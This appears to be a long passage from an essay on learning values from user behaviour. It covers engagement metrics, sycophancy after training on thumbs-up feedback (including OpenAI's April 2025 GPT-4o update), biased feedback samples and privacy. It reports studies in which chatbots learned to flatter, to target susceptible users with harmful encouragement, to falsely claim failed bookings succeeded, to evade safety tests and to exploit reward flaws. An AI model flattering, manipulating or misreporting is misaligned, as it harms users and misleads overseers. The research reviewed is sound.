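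| Padded out | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 2 |
| More moreish | 2 | 0.8 | 0.75 | 8 | 2 |
| Even more moreish | 2 | 0.8 | 0.83 | 10 | 0 |
| Too moreish | 2 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |

In three of these cases the user views ten items, but their welfare is 10, 2 or 0. A platform that measures only visit length can't tell these cases apart. If it kept making its content more moreish, visits would grow longer until the user suddenly quit.

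Kleinberg and colleagues proved that there are only two ways the content that maximises engagement can be worse for users than the best content available. It may be more moreish, or it may hold their interest for longer while giving them less value per item, like a series of instructional videos where one short video would have been enough. The second problem can arise even if users never act on impulse. They also proved that maximising engagement is nearly the best policy when no content is very moreish and all of it has roughly equal value.

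In the model, moreishness can benefit users if the more tempting videos are also more enjoyable. Making content more tempting can then increase both engagement and welfare up to a point, after which welfare falls while engagement keeps rising.

The platform in this model wants to make its users happy, so the harm comes entirely from misreading their behaviour. But the researchers chose to treat system 2's preferences as the user's real ones, and they couldn't have derived that choice from behaviour alone. Someone who thinks an hour of mindless scrolling is good for a tired person would calculate welfare differently from the same data.

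### Counting choices without their strength

Users' welfare can suffer even if they never make a bad choice. Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar (2024), in *The Fault in Our Recommendations*, studied a platform that recommends two items at a time to users who always pick the best option for them, which may be to leave. Everyone gets moderate value from popular items. Niche items have zero or negative value for most people, but a few enthusiasts love them. If enthusiasts make up 1 per cent of users, for example, a niche item has a basic value of 99 to them and −1 to everyone else, so its average value is zero.

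A click counts the same whether the item is worth 1 or 99 to the user. Besbes and colleagues proved that, when enthusiasts for niche items are rare enough, a platform maximises engagement by recommending only popular items. The platform then cannot identify the enthusiasts, because it never offers them niche items.

The researchers compared this with a policy that starts by offering one popular and one niche item. It keeps offering both while the user's choices suggest they may be an enthusiast, and otherwise switches to popular items. For a platform that gives future visits almost as much weight as the present one, the mixed policy reduced engagement by 0.12 per cent and raised users' average utility by 53.4 per cent. For one that gives weight only to the present visit, engagement fell by 10.6 per cent and utility rose by 29.3 per cent.

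Those figures come from an extreme case in which enthusiasts are extremely rare and their enjoyment is enormous. They receive all of the gain, while everyone else does slightly worse during the trial period. The result therefore depends on comparing how strongly different people feel, and we can infer this from their choices only if we assume that everyone's choices follow their values equally closely. In simulations where tastes were less extreme and the platform didn't know how they were distributed, a similar policy still produced large gains in utility with little loss of engagement when few users liked niche items.

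Under the mixed policy, a platform learns more from users' choices by giving them better options, without ever asking how satisfied they are. A platform can therefore sometimes make the second premise true by changing what it shows.

### Combining several kinds of behaviour

An observer might try to avoid the problem by looking at more than votes. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, developed a way to combine different kinds of evidence. They treat everything a person does as a choice from a set of options, and infer the person's goals from these choices by assuming that people are noisily rational.

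To infer values from behaviour, an observer has to specify what the person's options were and what each would have led to. Someone who switches off a robot could have done nothing and let it finish what it had started, so they evidently preferred that it stay where it was. The same reasoning applies to words. A robot could obey "Do not go into the water" by never moving, but a person who wanted that would probably have said "Stay there".

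To combine several signals, the observer multiplies their probabilities:

P(all signals | values) = P(signal 1 | values) × P(signal 2 | values) × …

Suppose we want to know whether the forum member likes a joke (u = 2) or dislikes it and votes perversely (u = −2, b = −1). The upvote has a probability of 0.88 either way, so it doesn't help. But suppose the member also saved the joke to read again, and that b is 1 for saving. The probability of saving it is 0.88 if they like it and 0.12 if they don't, so the save multiplies the odds that they like it by about seven.

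That conclusion depends on assuming that people save what they like. If b were −1 for saving too, both explanations would again give 0.88, so combining signals helps only if the observer already trusts at least one of them.

Multiplying also assumes that the signals are independent once we know the person's values. Suppose the member saved and shared the joke in one burst of enthusiasm, and b is 1 for sharing too. The formula would count that burst twice and multiply the odds of liking over disliking by about 55 instead of about seven. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that the observer may be wrong about which options the person considered, and that a bad model of human choice could leave a system with worse goals than a designer would have written by hand.

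The method can also use the kind of feedback a person chooses to give. Someone who switches a robot off could have corrected it instead, which suggests they thought the situation was too bad for a correction. A chatbot's developers could also learn from a user who leaves without complaining, if they can tell that the user wasn't just satisfied.

### Asking people as well

The obvious remedy for Sen's complaint that economists ignore other sources of information is to ask people what they want. Kleinberg and colleagues propose that platforms ask users how long they want to spend on the site and compare the answers with how long they stay. In the table, the user of the "even more moreish" content wanted to see 5 items and saw 10. The platform can work out the value of p from the extra 5 items, but not from the length of the visit alone.

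Surveys produce far less data than clicks, so the researchers suggest using surveys to find out when engagement is a good guide. The platform can rely more on engagement if users report being happier after changes that lengthen their visits, and should rely on it less if they report being less happy. Some behaviour also suggests that content is moreish, such as longer visits from a shrinking number of people, or many users leaving as soon as they are reminded to take a break.

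Answering a survey is also behaviour, so Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem applies to it. An observer who assumed nothing about honesty or self-knowledge could interpret "I want to spend less time here" as the words of someone who wants to spend more. Few people would take that interpretation seriously, because we normally assume that people have some idea of what they want and usually mean what they say. That assumption is weaker for embarrassing subjects and for influences people don't notice, such as a comment's position on the page.

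## What goes wrong when a system is optimised for unreflective approval?

The system learns to do whatever gets approval, and flattering people or hiding bad news can get more of it than helping them. Users can give a thumbs-up in a second, before they know whether the advice was any good. Counting these clicks may give developers a fair idea of which finished model people like, but training on them may produce a model that gets more clicks while serving people worse.

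### Why a good measure can be a bad target

Approval is a good measure of quality when the two rise and fall together. They often do among ordinary chatbot answers, because helpful answers please people. But training favours any change that raises approval, including changes that please people without helping them. Answers that please without helping may have been rare when the developers checked that approval tracked quality, so that check is weak evidence that it will still do so after training. This problem is known as Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart.

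Suppose a user shows a chatbot a business plan with a serious flaw. An honest reply points out the flaw, and a flattering one praises the plan. The developer scores each reply with this formula, where w is the weight on thumbs-up clicks:

total reward = main reward + w × thumbs-up reward

| Reply | Main reward | Thumbs-up reward | Total if w = 0.25 | Total if w = 0.5 | Total if w = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
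| Honest | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.925 | 1.05 | 1.175 |
| Flattering | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.825 | 1.05 | 1.275 |

The flattering reply gets the higher total reward once w passes 0.5, even though neither reply has changed and the main reward is still higher for the honest one. If the developer halves the main reward's weight, the threshold falls to 0.25.

Meta tried this in practice with the heart emoji that users of its Meta AI chatbot can leave on a reply. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict which replies would get a heart. Across ten versions of the chatbot that had not been trained directly to earn hearts, the model's predictions closely tracked changes in how often users left hearts, with a correlation of 0.95.

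The researchers then made hearts part of the reward, alongside fixed weights of 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for safety. Users left 9.7 per cent more hearts when hearts had a weight of 0.1 than when they had none, and 28 per cent more when the weight was 0.3. The chatbot's tone became more positive and bubbly, but its scores for helpfulness and safety fell, and helpfulness fell further at the higher weight. Han and colleagues say in their introduction that the model maintained both qualities, which seems inconsistent with those results.

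They also warn that too much weight on hearts can lead a model to keep ending its replies with lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!" Users often left a heart when ending a conversation warmly, so the model may have learned to end conversations that way. The heart predictor also gave lower scores to some proper refusals, because people rarely send a heart to a chatbot that has refused their request. Filtering out unsafe examples hardly helped.

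### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case is an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI released in ChatGPT on 24 and 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, and this update added one based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The company believes its changes together weakened the main reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check". This resembles the business-plan example, although OpenAI doesn't give the signals' weights.

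Before the release, OpenAI had three kinds of evidence about how the model behaved:

- Offline tests, which run a model on fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good. None of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases tracked sycophancy.
- In A/B tests, which give different versions to different users, the small number of people who tried the update seemed to like it.
- Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off. They were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy.

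The A/B tests were unlikely to catch the problem because they measured much the same kind of approval that OpenAI had used in training. OpenAI judges such tests by thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, so a model that had learned to flatter people would pass. OpenAI gave the users' reaction more weight than the testers' doubts and released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

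By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model wasn't behaving as it should. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a chatbot receives before a conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first explanation, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". It later wrote, more cautiously, that the update had also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and that each change may have contributed. Neither account reports training the same update without the thumbs-up data, which could have shown how much that data mattered. The episode is therefore better evidence that approval can hide sycophancy than that thumbs-up data alone produced it.

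OpenAI promised to block future releases over problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality, even if the A/B tests looked good. It also said it would test for sycophancy before each release, invite volunteers to try some models early, and give long-term satisfaction much more weight when using feedback.

### How OpenAI has used feedback since

OpenAI wrote in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025) that it had "changed how we use feedback", but did not explain how. It was also working on better measures of ChatGPT's long-term usefulness. But it still tracked whether people came back daily, weekly or monthly, and treated this as a sign of usefulness. A return visit takes more commitment than a click, but people may also return to a chatbot because it flatters them.

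User signals soon became a priority again. Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges 'Code Red' ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, sent staff a memo on 1 December calling for a "surge" to improve ChatGPT. The memo referred to user signals, according to the Wall Street Journal's *Sam Altman's Sprint to Correct OpenAI's Direction and Fend Off Google*, as quoted in a reader's online notes.

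According to the Journal, GPT-4o had become popular largely because OpenAI trained it on users' choices in head-to-head comparisons, which ChatGPT showed millions of times a day. Early versions trained heavily this way had improved little on internal tests of science or reasoning. Engineers kept relying on users' choices for later updates, although some staff had warned against overusing them. If this is right, the April update continued an existing reliance on users' immediate preferences.

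Some people had a lasting preference for GPT-4o. Fortune (2026) reported that users protested when OpenAI announced it would retire the model on 13 February 2026, partly because they found the newer GPT-5.2 cold. OpenAI said that 0.1 per cent of ChatGPT's users still chose GPT-4o every day, which Fortune estimated could be about 100,000 people. Those who had tried both models and argued publicly for the old one may well endorse their preference, even if much of the model's original appeal came from quick approval.

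### Learning to target susceptible users

A chatbot doesn't have to flatter everyone to earn more approval. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested whether training could teach a model to treat people differently according to how easily it could influence them. They used simulated users, played by language models, and repeated four steps:

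1. Simulated users talked to a chatbot, which began as Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training.
2. The users rated its replies.
3. Software labelled especially good ratings as thumbs-up and especially bad ones as thumbs-down.
4. Training made the approved replies more likely and the others less likely, and the next round began with the updated model.

The researchers continued until the ratings stopped rising. They chose four situations in which they expected users to reward bad behaviour:

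| Situation | What tended to earn approval | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| A user in a therapy-style chat wants to do something harmful | Support for the idea | Encourage violence, theft or drug use |
| The tool for booking a ticket fails | Not mentioning the error | Claim that the booking had worked, or talk the user out of the trip |
| A user wonders whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | The user trying it and enjoying it | Leave out the dangers |
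| A user asks a political question | Agreement | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

At first, every simulated user rewarded such behaviour. That is unrealistic for the therapy-style chats, since many people would value hearing a difficult truth. The researchers therefore repeated that test with only 2 per cent of users rewarding harmful encouragement. The model learned to encourage those users while giving the others appropriate advice.

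A calculation with invented numbers shows why training favours this. Suppose sound advice earns an average rating of 0.9 from most users but 0.3 from the susceptible 2 per cent, while harmful encouragement earns 0.1 from most users and 0.9 from that 2 per cent.

| Policy | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Sound advice for everyone | 0.98 × 0.9 + 0.02 × 0.3 = 0.888 |
| Encouragement for everyone | 0.98 × 0.1 + 0.02 × 0.9 = 0.116 |
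| Sound advice for most, encouragement for the susceptible | 0.98 × 0.9 + 0.02 × 0.9 = 0.900 |

Targeting gives the highest average, but only by 0.012. A developer watching the average would see a slight improvement, and someone who sampled conversations at random would mostly find good advice.

In the experiment, background information described susceptible users as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, so the model could recognise them. Williams and colleagues found that targeting also emerged when they didn't tell the model these users were gullible.

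The safeguards worked poorly. The researchers first mixed ordinary safety examples into the training data, in proportions of up to 75 per cent. This did little to reduce harmful behaviour in the therapy-style chats, but it improved the model's scores on standard tests, so the model looked safer than it was.

They then had another model, GPT-4o-mini, remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but no version of the filter worked best everywhere. In the booking task, the model stopped lying about successful bookings and learned to discourage people from booking at all, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The filter was worse at detecting this kind of harm.

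Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity also missed much of the problem. When only 2 per cent of users were susceptible, the trained model scored about the same as the original. These tests are unlikely to contain the cues that trigger the harmful behaviour.

These results show that models can learn to manipulate users when feedback rewards it, but not how often real users would reward it. Williams and colleagues wrote the instructions for the simulated users and acknowledge that the setup for advice about risky acts was unrealistic. They got similar results with Gemma 2 models of up to 27 billion parameters, but all these models are small and old by 2026 standards.

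There is some evidence from real people. Williams and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Wen and colleagues in which RLHF led models to mislead human evaluators about factual and coding questions. Cursor's coding model also learned to exploit flaws in its reward during live training, though it did this by avoiding penalties rather than manipulating users.

### What flattering advice does to people

Training on people's ratings matters more if the flattery they rate highly also harms them. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested the effects of flattery in advice about personal conflicts. They first gave 11 models posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a subreddit where people describe a dispute and members judge who was at fault. The models sided with the poster in 51 per cent of cases where members had judged the poster to be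 at fault.

In the most realistic of three experiments, 800 people recalled a real conflict and discussed it with GPT-4o for eight rounds. One group got a version that approved of what they had done, and the other got a version that disapproved. The table shows how the first group's average answers differed from the second's.

| Participants' answers | Difference with the approving chatbot |
|---|---|
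| How far they had been in the right | +25% |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | −10% |
| Quality of the chatbot's responses | +9% |
| Trust in the chatbot's ability | +8% |
| Likelihood of using it again for similar questions | +13% |

People therefore gave better ratings to the chatbot that left them less willing to repair the relationship. The effects on participants' judgement were larger in the other two experiments, in which they imagined themselves in a dispute and read a single reply. When they wrote to the other person, 50 per cent of those who had read an approving reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75 per cent of the rest.

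In one of these experiments, the researchers told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had. People trusted the supposed AI less, but its reply influenced their judgement just as much.

The experiments measured what people intended, not whether they later made amends. In the live chats, the researchers couldn't independently verify who had been at fault, so an apology wasn't always the right outcome.

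A larger problem is that the disapproving chatbot used for comparison had instructions to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", as Cheng, Lee and colleagues explained in their 2025 preprint. Some of the difference may therefore come from scolding one group rather than from flattering the other.

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) compared a sycophantic chatbot with a neutral one in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. In a test with 1,099 people, a single conversation with the sycophantic chatbot didn't make them blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. The questions differed from those Cheng and colleagues asked, but the result suggests that flattery alone may do less damage in one conversation than their figures imply.

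When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people talk to unlabelled sycophantic, neutral and challenging chatbots, 54.6 per cent chose the sycophantic one as the chatbot they most wanted to keep talking to. These people were more likely than the other participants to say that their chosen chatbot understood them best, but no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice. In a separate survey, people had said that emotional support and validation mattered much more to them from someone close than from an AI.

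More flattery doesn't always win more approval. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) gave GPT-5.4-mini different instructions and tested how often each version stuck to accurate answers when a simulated user pushed back. In two further studies, about 400 people discussed policy with one of these versions or got its feedback on their emails.

| Version | Accuracy under pressure | How participants rated it |
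|---|---|---|
| Told to put accuracy first | 81.9% | Less respectful and satisfying than the others |
| No special instructions | 59.6% | No significant difference from the flattering versions |
| Told to agree, even against the facts | 8.7% | No significant difference from the version without instructions |

Participants may have disliked being contradicted more than they enjoyed extra praise. The ordinary model already agreed with users a lot, so there may have been little approval left to gain. Naveed and Fain found no significant difference in how often people changed their opinions or in the quality of their finished emails. But with only about 50 participants per version in each study, they could have missed small effects.

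People may also correct for flattery. Conlon (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, tested AI advice on 1,500 participants across 30 decision tasks. The advice was sycophantic, but it narrowed the gap between people who initially leaned in opposite directions. Conlon suggests that people discount the flattery on average and still learn something from the advice. Sycophancy can therefore be compatible with better decisions, at least when the advice also contains useful information.

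### When a system changes what people want

Besides misreading or exploiting a user's existing preferences, a system can change them to earn approval. If some tastes are easier to satisfy than others, moving people towards the easier ones will raise engagement.

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, simulated this with a program that recommends items to users. They represented both the user's preferences, u, and an item, x, as lists of numbers. Multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results gives the item's value to the user:

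value = u₁x₁ + u₂x₂ + …

The simulated users' preferences changed as they used the system. Users who expected to see mostly one kind of item gradually came to like it more, because liking it made the feed more enjoyable. Users with certain tastes also chose more predictably, which made them easier to keep engaged.

The researchers compared a short-sighted recommender, which maximised engagement with the next choice, to one that planned ahead to maximise engagement over time. They then evaluated the same choices by the user's preferences at that moment, by the user's original preferences, and by the preferences the user would have developed if the recommendations had been random.

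| Recommender | Current preferences | Original preferences | Preferences after random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Planning ahead | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Planning ahead, with a penalty for shifting preferences | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The unpenalised planner looks best when judged by users' current preferences, which are the ones that engagement reflects. But the items users chose from its recommendations had slightly negative value when judged by their original preferences. The planner had shifted users towards tastes it could satisfy more easily.

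Satisfaction proves little when a system can influence preferences. Suppose a history forum shows its members mostly jokes for a year, and they lose interest in sourced answers. They may then say in a survey that they are satisfied. They might have said they were just as satisfied if the forum had shown them good sourced answers and their tastes had stayed the same. Both reports would be sincere, so we couldn't tell from the survey alone whether the change had been good for them.

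Their original preferences can't settle the matter either, because people often welcome a change in taste. Someone who learns to enjoy opera hasn't necessarily been manipulated. Carroll and colleagues used random recommendations to approximate how tastes might develop without the system's influence, but they acknowledge that their penalty could also discourage harmless changes. It also reduced engagement from 7.49 to 5.28, or about 30 per cent, though they describe the loss as slight.

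The researchers designed the simulation so that a recommender that plans ahead would benefit from shifting users' preferences, and they note that not every real setting will work this way. They also wrote in 2022 that nobody had yet measured how much of this undesirable influence occurs in practice.

The three-week experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues offers some evidence about real people. They assigned 1,364 participants to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot discussed personal problems with it about every other day. People usually preferred to ask friends and family for advice, but this preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale in the sycophantic group than in the neutral group.

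The sycophantic group rated their conversations as more helpful and felt more understood by the chatbot as the weeks went on. But they were slightly less satisfied with their real-life social interactions (5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group), although they spent no less time with other people. A company that looked only at conversation ratings would have judged the sycophantic chatbot a success. The effects were small, and the researchers had deliberately chosen topics where uncritical support could do harm, so everyday use might have less effect.

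### What user feedback can catch

Feedback from users can also expose failures that other tests miss, because users can report problems that developers never thought to test for. GPT-4o's update did well in OpenAI's offline tests, but within two days of the full release the company had recognised the problem by monitoring early use and other signals, including user feedback. OpenAI also says that a thumbs-down usually means something has gone wrong, and that real use helps it notice subtle changes in tone.

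Developers can use these signals as a warning without training on them. Han and colleagues suggest blocking any new model that scores worse on their heart predictor, while checking helpfulness, factual accuracy and safety separately. This optimises for hearts less strongly than training does, but a company that tests many versions and always releases the one with the most hearts is still selecting for hearts.

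Complaints also need interpretation. A thumbs-down on the honest reply about the business plan might mean that the chatbot misunderstood the plan, or that the user didn't like hearing about the flaw. A reviewer who reads the conversation can often tell which, and can then correct the mistake or leave the honest answer alone. A reward based only on clicks would penalise the reply equally in either case.

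## Whose behaviour is recorded, and did they agree to it?

Most votes and feedback clicks come from an active minority, so this data alone can't show what everyone else thinks. People whose behaviour companies record have usually accepted terms that allow it, but probably few have read those terms closely. Their behaviour can also reveal private facts they never meant to share.

### Who votes on Reddit?

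For *Consumers and Curators* (2017), Glenski, Pennycuff and Weninger recruited 309 Reddit users to install a browser extension that logged their clicks, page loads and votes for a year from August 2015. About half of them voted in less than 1 per cent of their interactions with the site.

Participants voted on 41,540 posts, 73 per cent of them without first opening the post or its comments. This isn't necessarily careless, since the title is sometimes the whole joke, but a vote on a headline is weak evidence about the article. People who voted a lot were about as likely to vote without looking further as people who voted rarely, so they don't seem to have been more careful readers.

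More people say they vote than you might expect from these logs. *GuessTheKarma* (2018) surveyed 2,162 players of a game based on Reddit images, and 63.4 per cent said they voted on posts, but only 12.9 per cent said they voted on the page that lists new posts. That small group probably has a large influence, since early votes affect how many other people see a post.

Both samples are old and consist of people keen enough on Reddit to install an extension or play a game about it. The share of all readers who vote is probably lower, especially since visitors who aren't logged in can't vote.

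### How a minority can set the apparent norm

Suppose a forum has 1,000 members, and in one month its 100 sarcastic comments get 1,000 votes. The most active 10 per cent of members cast 70 per cent of those votes, and they always upvote sarcasm. The other 90 per cent dislike sarcasm and cast the remaining votes, all of them downvotes.

| | Active members | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Number of members | 100 | 900 |
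| Votes on sarcastic comments | 700 upvotes | 300 downvotes |
| Votes per member | 7 | 0.33 |

The average sarcastic comment gets 7 upvotes and 3 downvotes, for a score of 4. A model trained on these scores would learn that the forum likes sarcasm, although nine in ten members dislike it. The minority can outvote the majority if its members vote more than nine times as often.

Counting each member once would reverse the result, but that requires knowing who cast each vote, and Reddit publishes only scores. Such a count also wouldn't show what members who never vote think. If 700 of the 900 never vote, all 300 downvotes came from the other 200, and nobody can tell from the votes whether the 700 like sarcasm, hate it or don't care. To find out, the forum would have to survey a random sample of them.

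The example shows only what could happen. Neither the browser logs nor the survey includes a comparison of voters' and non-voters' tastes, so they can't show how often an active minority misrepresents a real forum.

### Who presses the feedback button?

Ratings of chatbots can be even rarer. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025) studied 372 developers who used an internal coding assistant at Google between March and May 2025. The developers sent about 36,000 messages and pressed thumbs-up or thumbs-down about 200 times, on 0.6 per cent of turns. Software detected positive or negative feeling in about 8 per cent of turns, and negative messages outnumbered positive ones by about seven to one. The software's labels matched people's judgements three-quarters of the time.

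People who rate an answer may also be unusually pleased or annoyed with it, so *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study that used ratings of Anthropic's chatbot Claude, treats them as a self-selected group. According to the study, changes in the ratings over time are still informative, but readers shouldn't compare their absolute levels with those for ordinary conversations.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how misleading the raw clicks can be. Suppose 800 of 1,000 conversations satisfy the user. If 1 per cent of satisfied users press thumbs-up and 10 per cent of dissatisfied users press thumbs-down:

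- thumbs-up: 800 × 0.01 = 8
- thumbs-down: 200 × 0.10 = 20

Only 29 per cent of the clicks are positive, although 80 per cent of users were satisfied. The same 28 clicks could come from 500 satisfied users, 1.6 per cent of whom clicked, and 500 dissatisfied users, 4 per cent of whom did. To choose between these explanations, the developer needs some idea of how likely each group is to click.

Morandi and Viswanathan (2026) tested a way to correct for this selection bias in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*. They took a public set of chatbot answers, treated GPT-4's scores as the true scores, and simulated users who were more likely to rate some topics and some kinds of experience than others. Their software grouped conversations by topic and weighted each topic by its share of all conversations rather than its share of the ratings.

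Averaging the clicks gave estimates that were off by 25 to 43 percentage points. The correction was off by 4 to 13 points when the researchers supplied rough information about response rates, while similar methods without that information were off by 22 to 33. These tests used simulated users, and real users may behave differently. The researchers also cite a deployed chatbot whose quality was estimated at 34 per cent from raw feedback and 83 per cent after correction, but those figures come from their own earlier filing.

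### People who left and comments that disappeared

Dissatisfied people may stop using an assistant, which makes the remaining users look happier than the whole group who tried it. Nam and colleagues found that developers who didn't return to the coding assistant in the second month of their study had written slightly more negative messages than those who did (a correlation of 0.15). The study left out anyone who had made ten requests or fewer, a cut-off based on the median, so it missed many people who tried the assistant briefly and gave up.

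Suppose 900 members of a forum dislike sarcasm, and half of them leave. If everyone else votes as before, sarcastic comments will still get 700 upvotes, but their downvotes will fall from 300 to 150. The share of upvotes rises from 70 to 82 per cent, although nobody has changed their mind. A researcher comparing the months before and after they left might conclude that the community had grown fonder of sarcasm.

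Removed comments cause a similar problem, especially if their authors stop posting. If moderators delete all criticism of the forum, members may seem unanimous in the comments and votes that remain. A model trained on those comments and votes would partly learn the moderators' preferences.

### When the norm itself is harmful

Even representative votes can be dangerous for a model to learn from. Suppose a member of a forum that encourages extreme dieting writes that they haven't eaten for three days. A reply admiring their willpower gets 40 upvotes, and one urging them to see a doctor gets downvoted. Correcting for timing or giving each member one vote wouldn't help, because the votes may accurately show what members want to hear. A model that learned this norm more accurately could do more harm with its replies.

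Many eating-disorder forums support recovery, and their wording can be hard to tell apart from that of forums that encourage the disorder. In *Norms Matter* (2018), Stevie Chancellor, Andrea Hu and Munmun De Choudhury compared r/loseit, a weight-loss subreddit, with r/proED, an eating-disorder community that Reddit has since banned. Members of the two subreddits used largely similar words, but in contexts that implied different goals. For example, "You can do this" might encourage someone on r/loseit to keep to a sensible diet and someone on r/proED to keep starving.

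Someone who recovers may leave a forum that encourages their illness, so its votes will come disproportionately from people who are still ill. Those who left and now regret upvoting replies that encouraged the illness have no way to show that in new votes. The same problem affects methods that learn from accepted replies without using votes, such as density-guided response optimisation.

A developer might still have a good reason to model a harmful norm. Moderators could use software that recognises coded praise for starvation, and a crisis service might need to understand what its users have been reading. But someone could also use the same model as a reward model to train a chatbot to produce such praise, so developers would need to control how others use the model.

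### What behaviour reveals about a person

A person's behaviour can reveal things they never meant to disclose. In 2013, Michal Kosinski, David Stillwell and Thore Graepel used Facebook likes to predict private traits of about 58,000 US volunteers. Their model combined many likes that each revealed little. Given one Democrat and one Republican, it correctly identified which was which about 85 per cent of the time. For gay and straight men the figure was 88 per cent, although fewer than 5 per cent of the gay users had liked explicitly gay-related pages.

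Language models can draw similar conclusions from ordinary writing. Robin Staab and colleagues at ETH Zurich reported in 2023 that GPT-4's first guesses about Reddit users' attributes, such as their location, age and income, were right about 85 per cent of the time. In one of their examples, someone's complaint about waiting for a "hook turn" on their commute suggests that they live in Melbourne, where drivers make these turns.

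Removing names from a text doesn't remove the clues about its writer in the meaning, context and style. *You Only Anonymize What Is Not Intent-Relevant* (2026) tests anonymisation software by having a language model use these clues, along with explicit details, to infer the writer's attributes from the original text and then from the anonymised version.

A model with web access can also find the author's name. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, tested this on 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News whose profiles linked to their LinkedIn pages. A language model summarised each person's posts, and the researchers removed names, links and other direct identifiers. An AI agent then searched the web for someone who matched the summary. It identified 226 people (67 per cent), named the wrong person 25 times and otherwise declined to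 guess. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

These users were easier to find than most, because people who link to their LinkedIn page aren't trying to hide. In a harder test, Lermen and colleagues tried to match comments by the same person across different film subreddits. When they required 99 per cent of the matches to be correct, their system found only 2.8 per cent of the people.

Conversations with a chatbot can identify people too. Anthropic published partly redacted interviews that an AI had conducted with 125 scientists. Lermen and colleagues ran their agent on the interviews with the 33 who had discussed their past research, and judged that it correctly identified nine of them. They had to check the matches by hand, so the exact number is uncertain.

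Ratings can be enough to identify a person, even without any text. Lermen and colleagues describe earlier research that matched anonymous Netflix ratings to public profiles on the film site IMDb using only a few films. Someone with a user's full voting history might do the same.

Wrong inferences can also harm people. Someone who asks a chatbot about insulin every day may be caring for a parent, but a company guessing from those questions might record that the user has diabetes.

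### What chatbot users have agreed to

*User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) examined the policies of the main US chatbot companies, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, mainly against California's privacy law. All six appeared to train on users' chats by default, and some offered no way to opt out. Four appeared to include children's chats, and some kept chats indefinitely. A user would have had to read at least six documents to learn OpenAI's terms.

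*Privacy Is Not Just Memorization!* (2025) gives more detail on the defaults as of about September 2025:

| Chatbot or company | What it used for training by default |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Consumers' chats, unless they opted out |
| OpenAI | Chats from free and Plus users, unless they opted out, but not from business customers |
| Google | Free users' chats, and feedback but not prompts from paying users |
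| Grok | All users' data |

The two studies differ slightly on Anthropic. King and colleagues dated the policies they studied to May 2025, but according to *Privacy Is Not Just Memorization!*, Anthropic required explicit consent until it changed its policy that September. Companies revise these terms often, so the details may have changed again.

Anthropic kept chats for 30 days if a user opted out and for five years otherwise. Google's default for Gemini was 18 months. Companies kept feedback for three to ten years, even after users deleted their accounts, so pressing thumbs-down could leave a longer-lasting record than the conversation alone.

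The companies have a reasonable case for using this data. Real conversations expose failures that developers didn't think to test for, and Cursor used such conversations to improve its coding model. When Anthropic announced its change in August 2025, it argued that users' chats would help it detect harmful content more accurately and improve future models. Training only on data from people who opt in could also make participation bias worse, because those people may be unusual.

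King and colleagues object that consent means knowingly agreeing to a particular use, and that people rarely read privacy policies or understand them when they do. Chats can contain health information, biometric data and uploaded files, which someone may have shared only to get help with a problem. They may also describe friends, patients or colleagues who never agreed to any use of their information.

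A company that treats an unchanged setting as consent is inferring a preference from behaviour. That inference is weak if the user didn't know the setting existed, just as a vote for a joke is weak evidence about a sourced answer the voter never saw. The companies' argument about representativeness is stronger, but they could address that concern by inviting a random sample of users to take part and paying them.

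### Who controls Reddit's posts?

Reddit's members keep the copyright in their posts, but by accepting its user agreement they give the company a broad licence to use them. Reddit sells AI companies access to these posts. Google agreed in 2024 to pay $60 million a year, and OpenAI has a similar deal. According to International Business Times' *Reddit Is Reportedly Not Renewing an AI Deal With Google* (2026), Reddit was reconsidering the Google deal in July 2026 because the AI summaries in Google's search results had reduced traffic to Reddit.

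Reddit earns far less from licensing than from advertising. Rijo (2026), in *Reddit ad revenue gains 54% to $847m as daily users stall*, reports that "other revenue", which includes licensing, made up $48 million of the company's $895 million in revenue in the third quarter of 2026.

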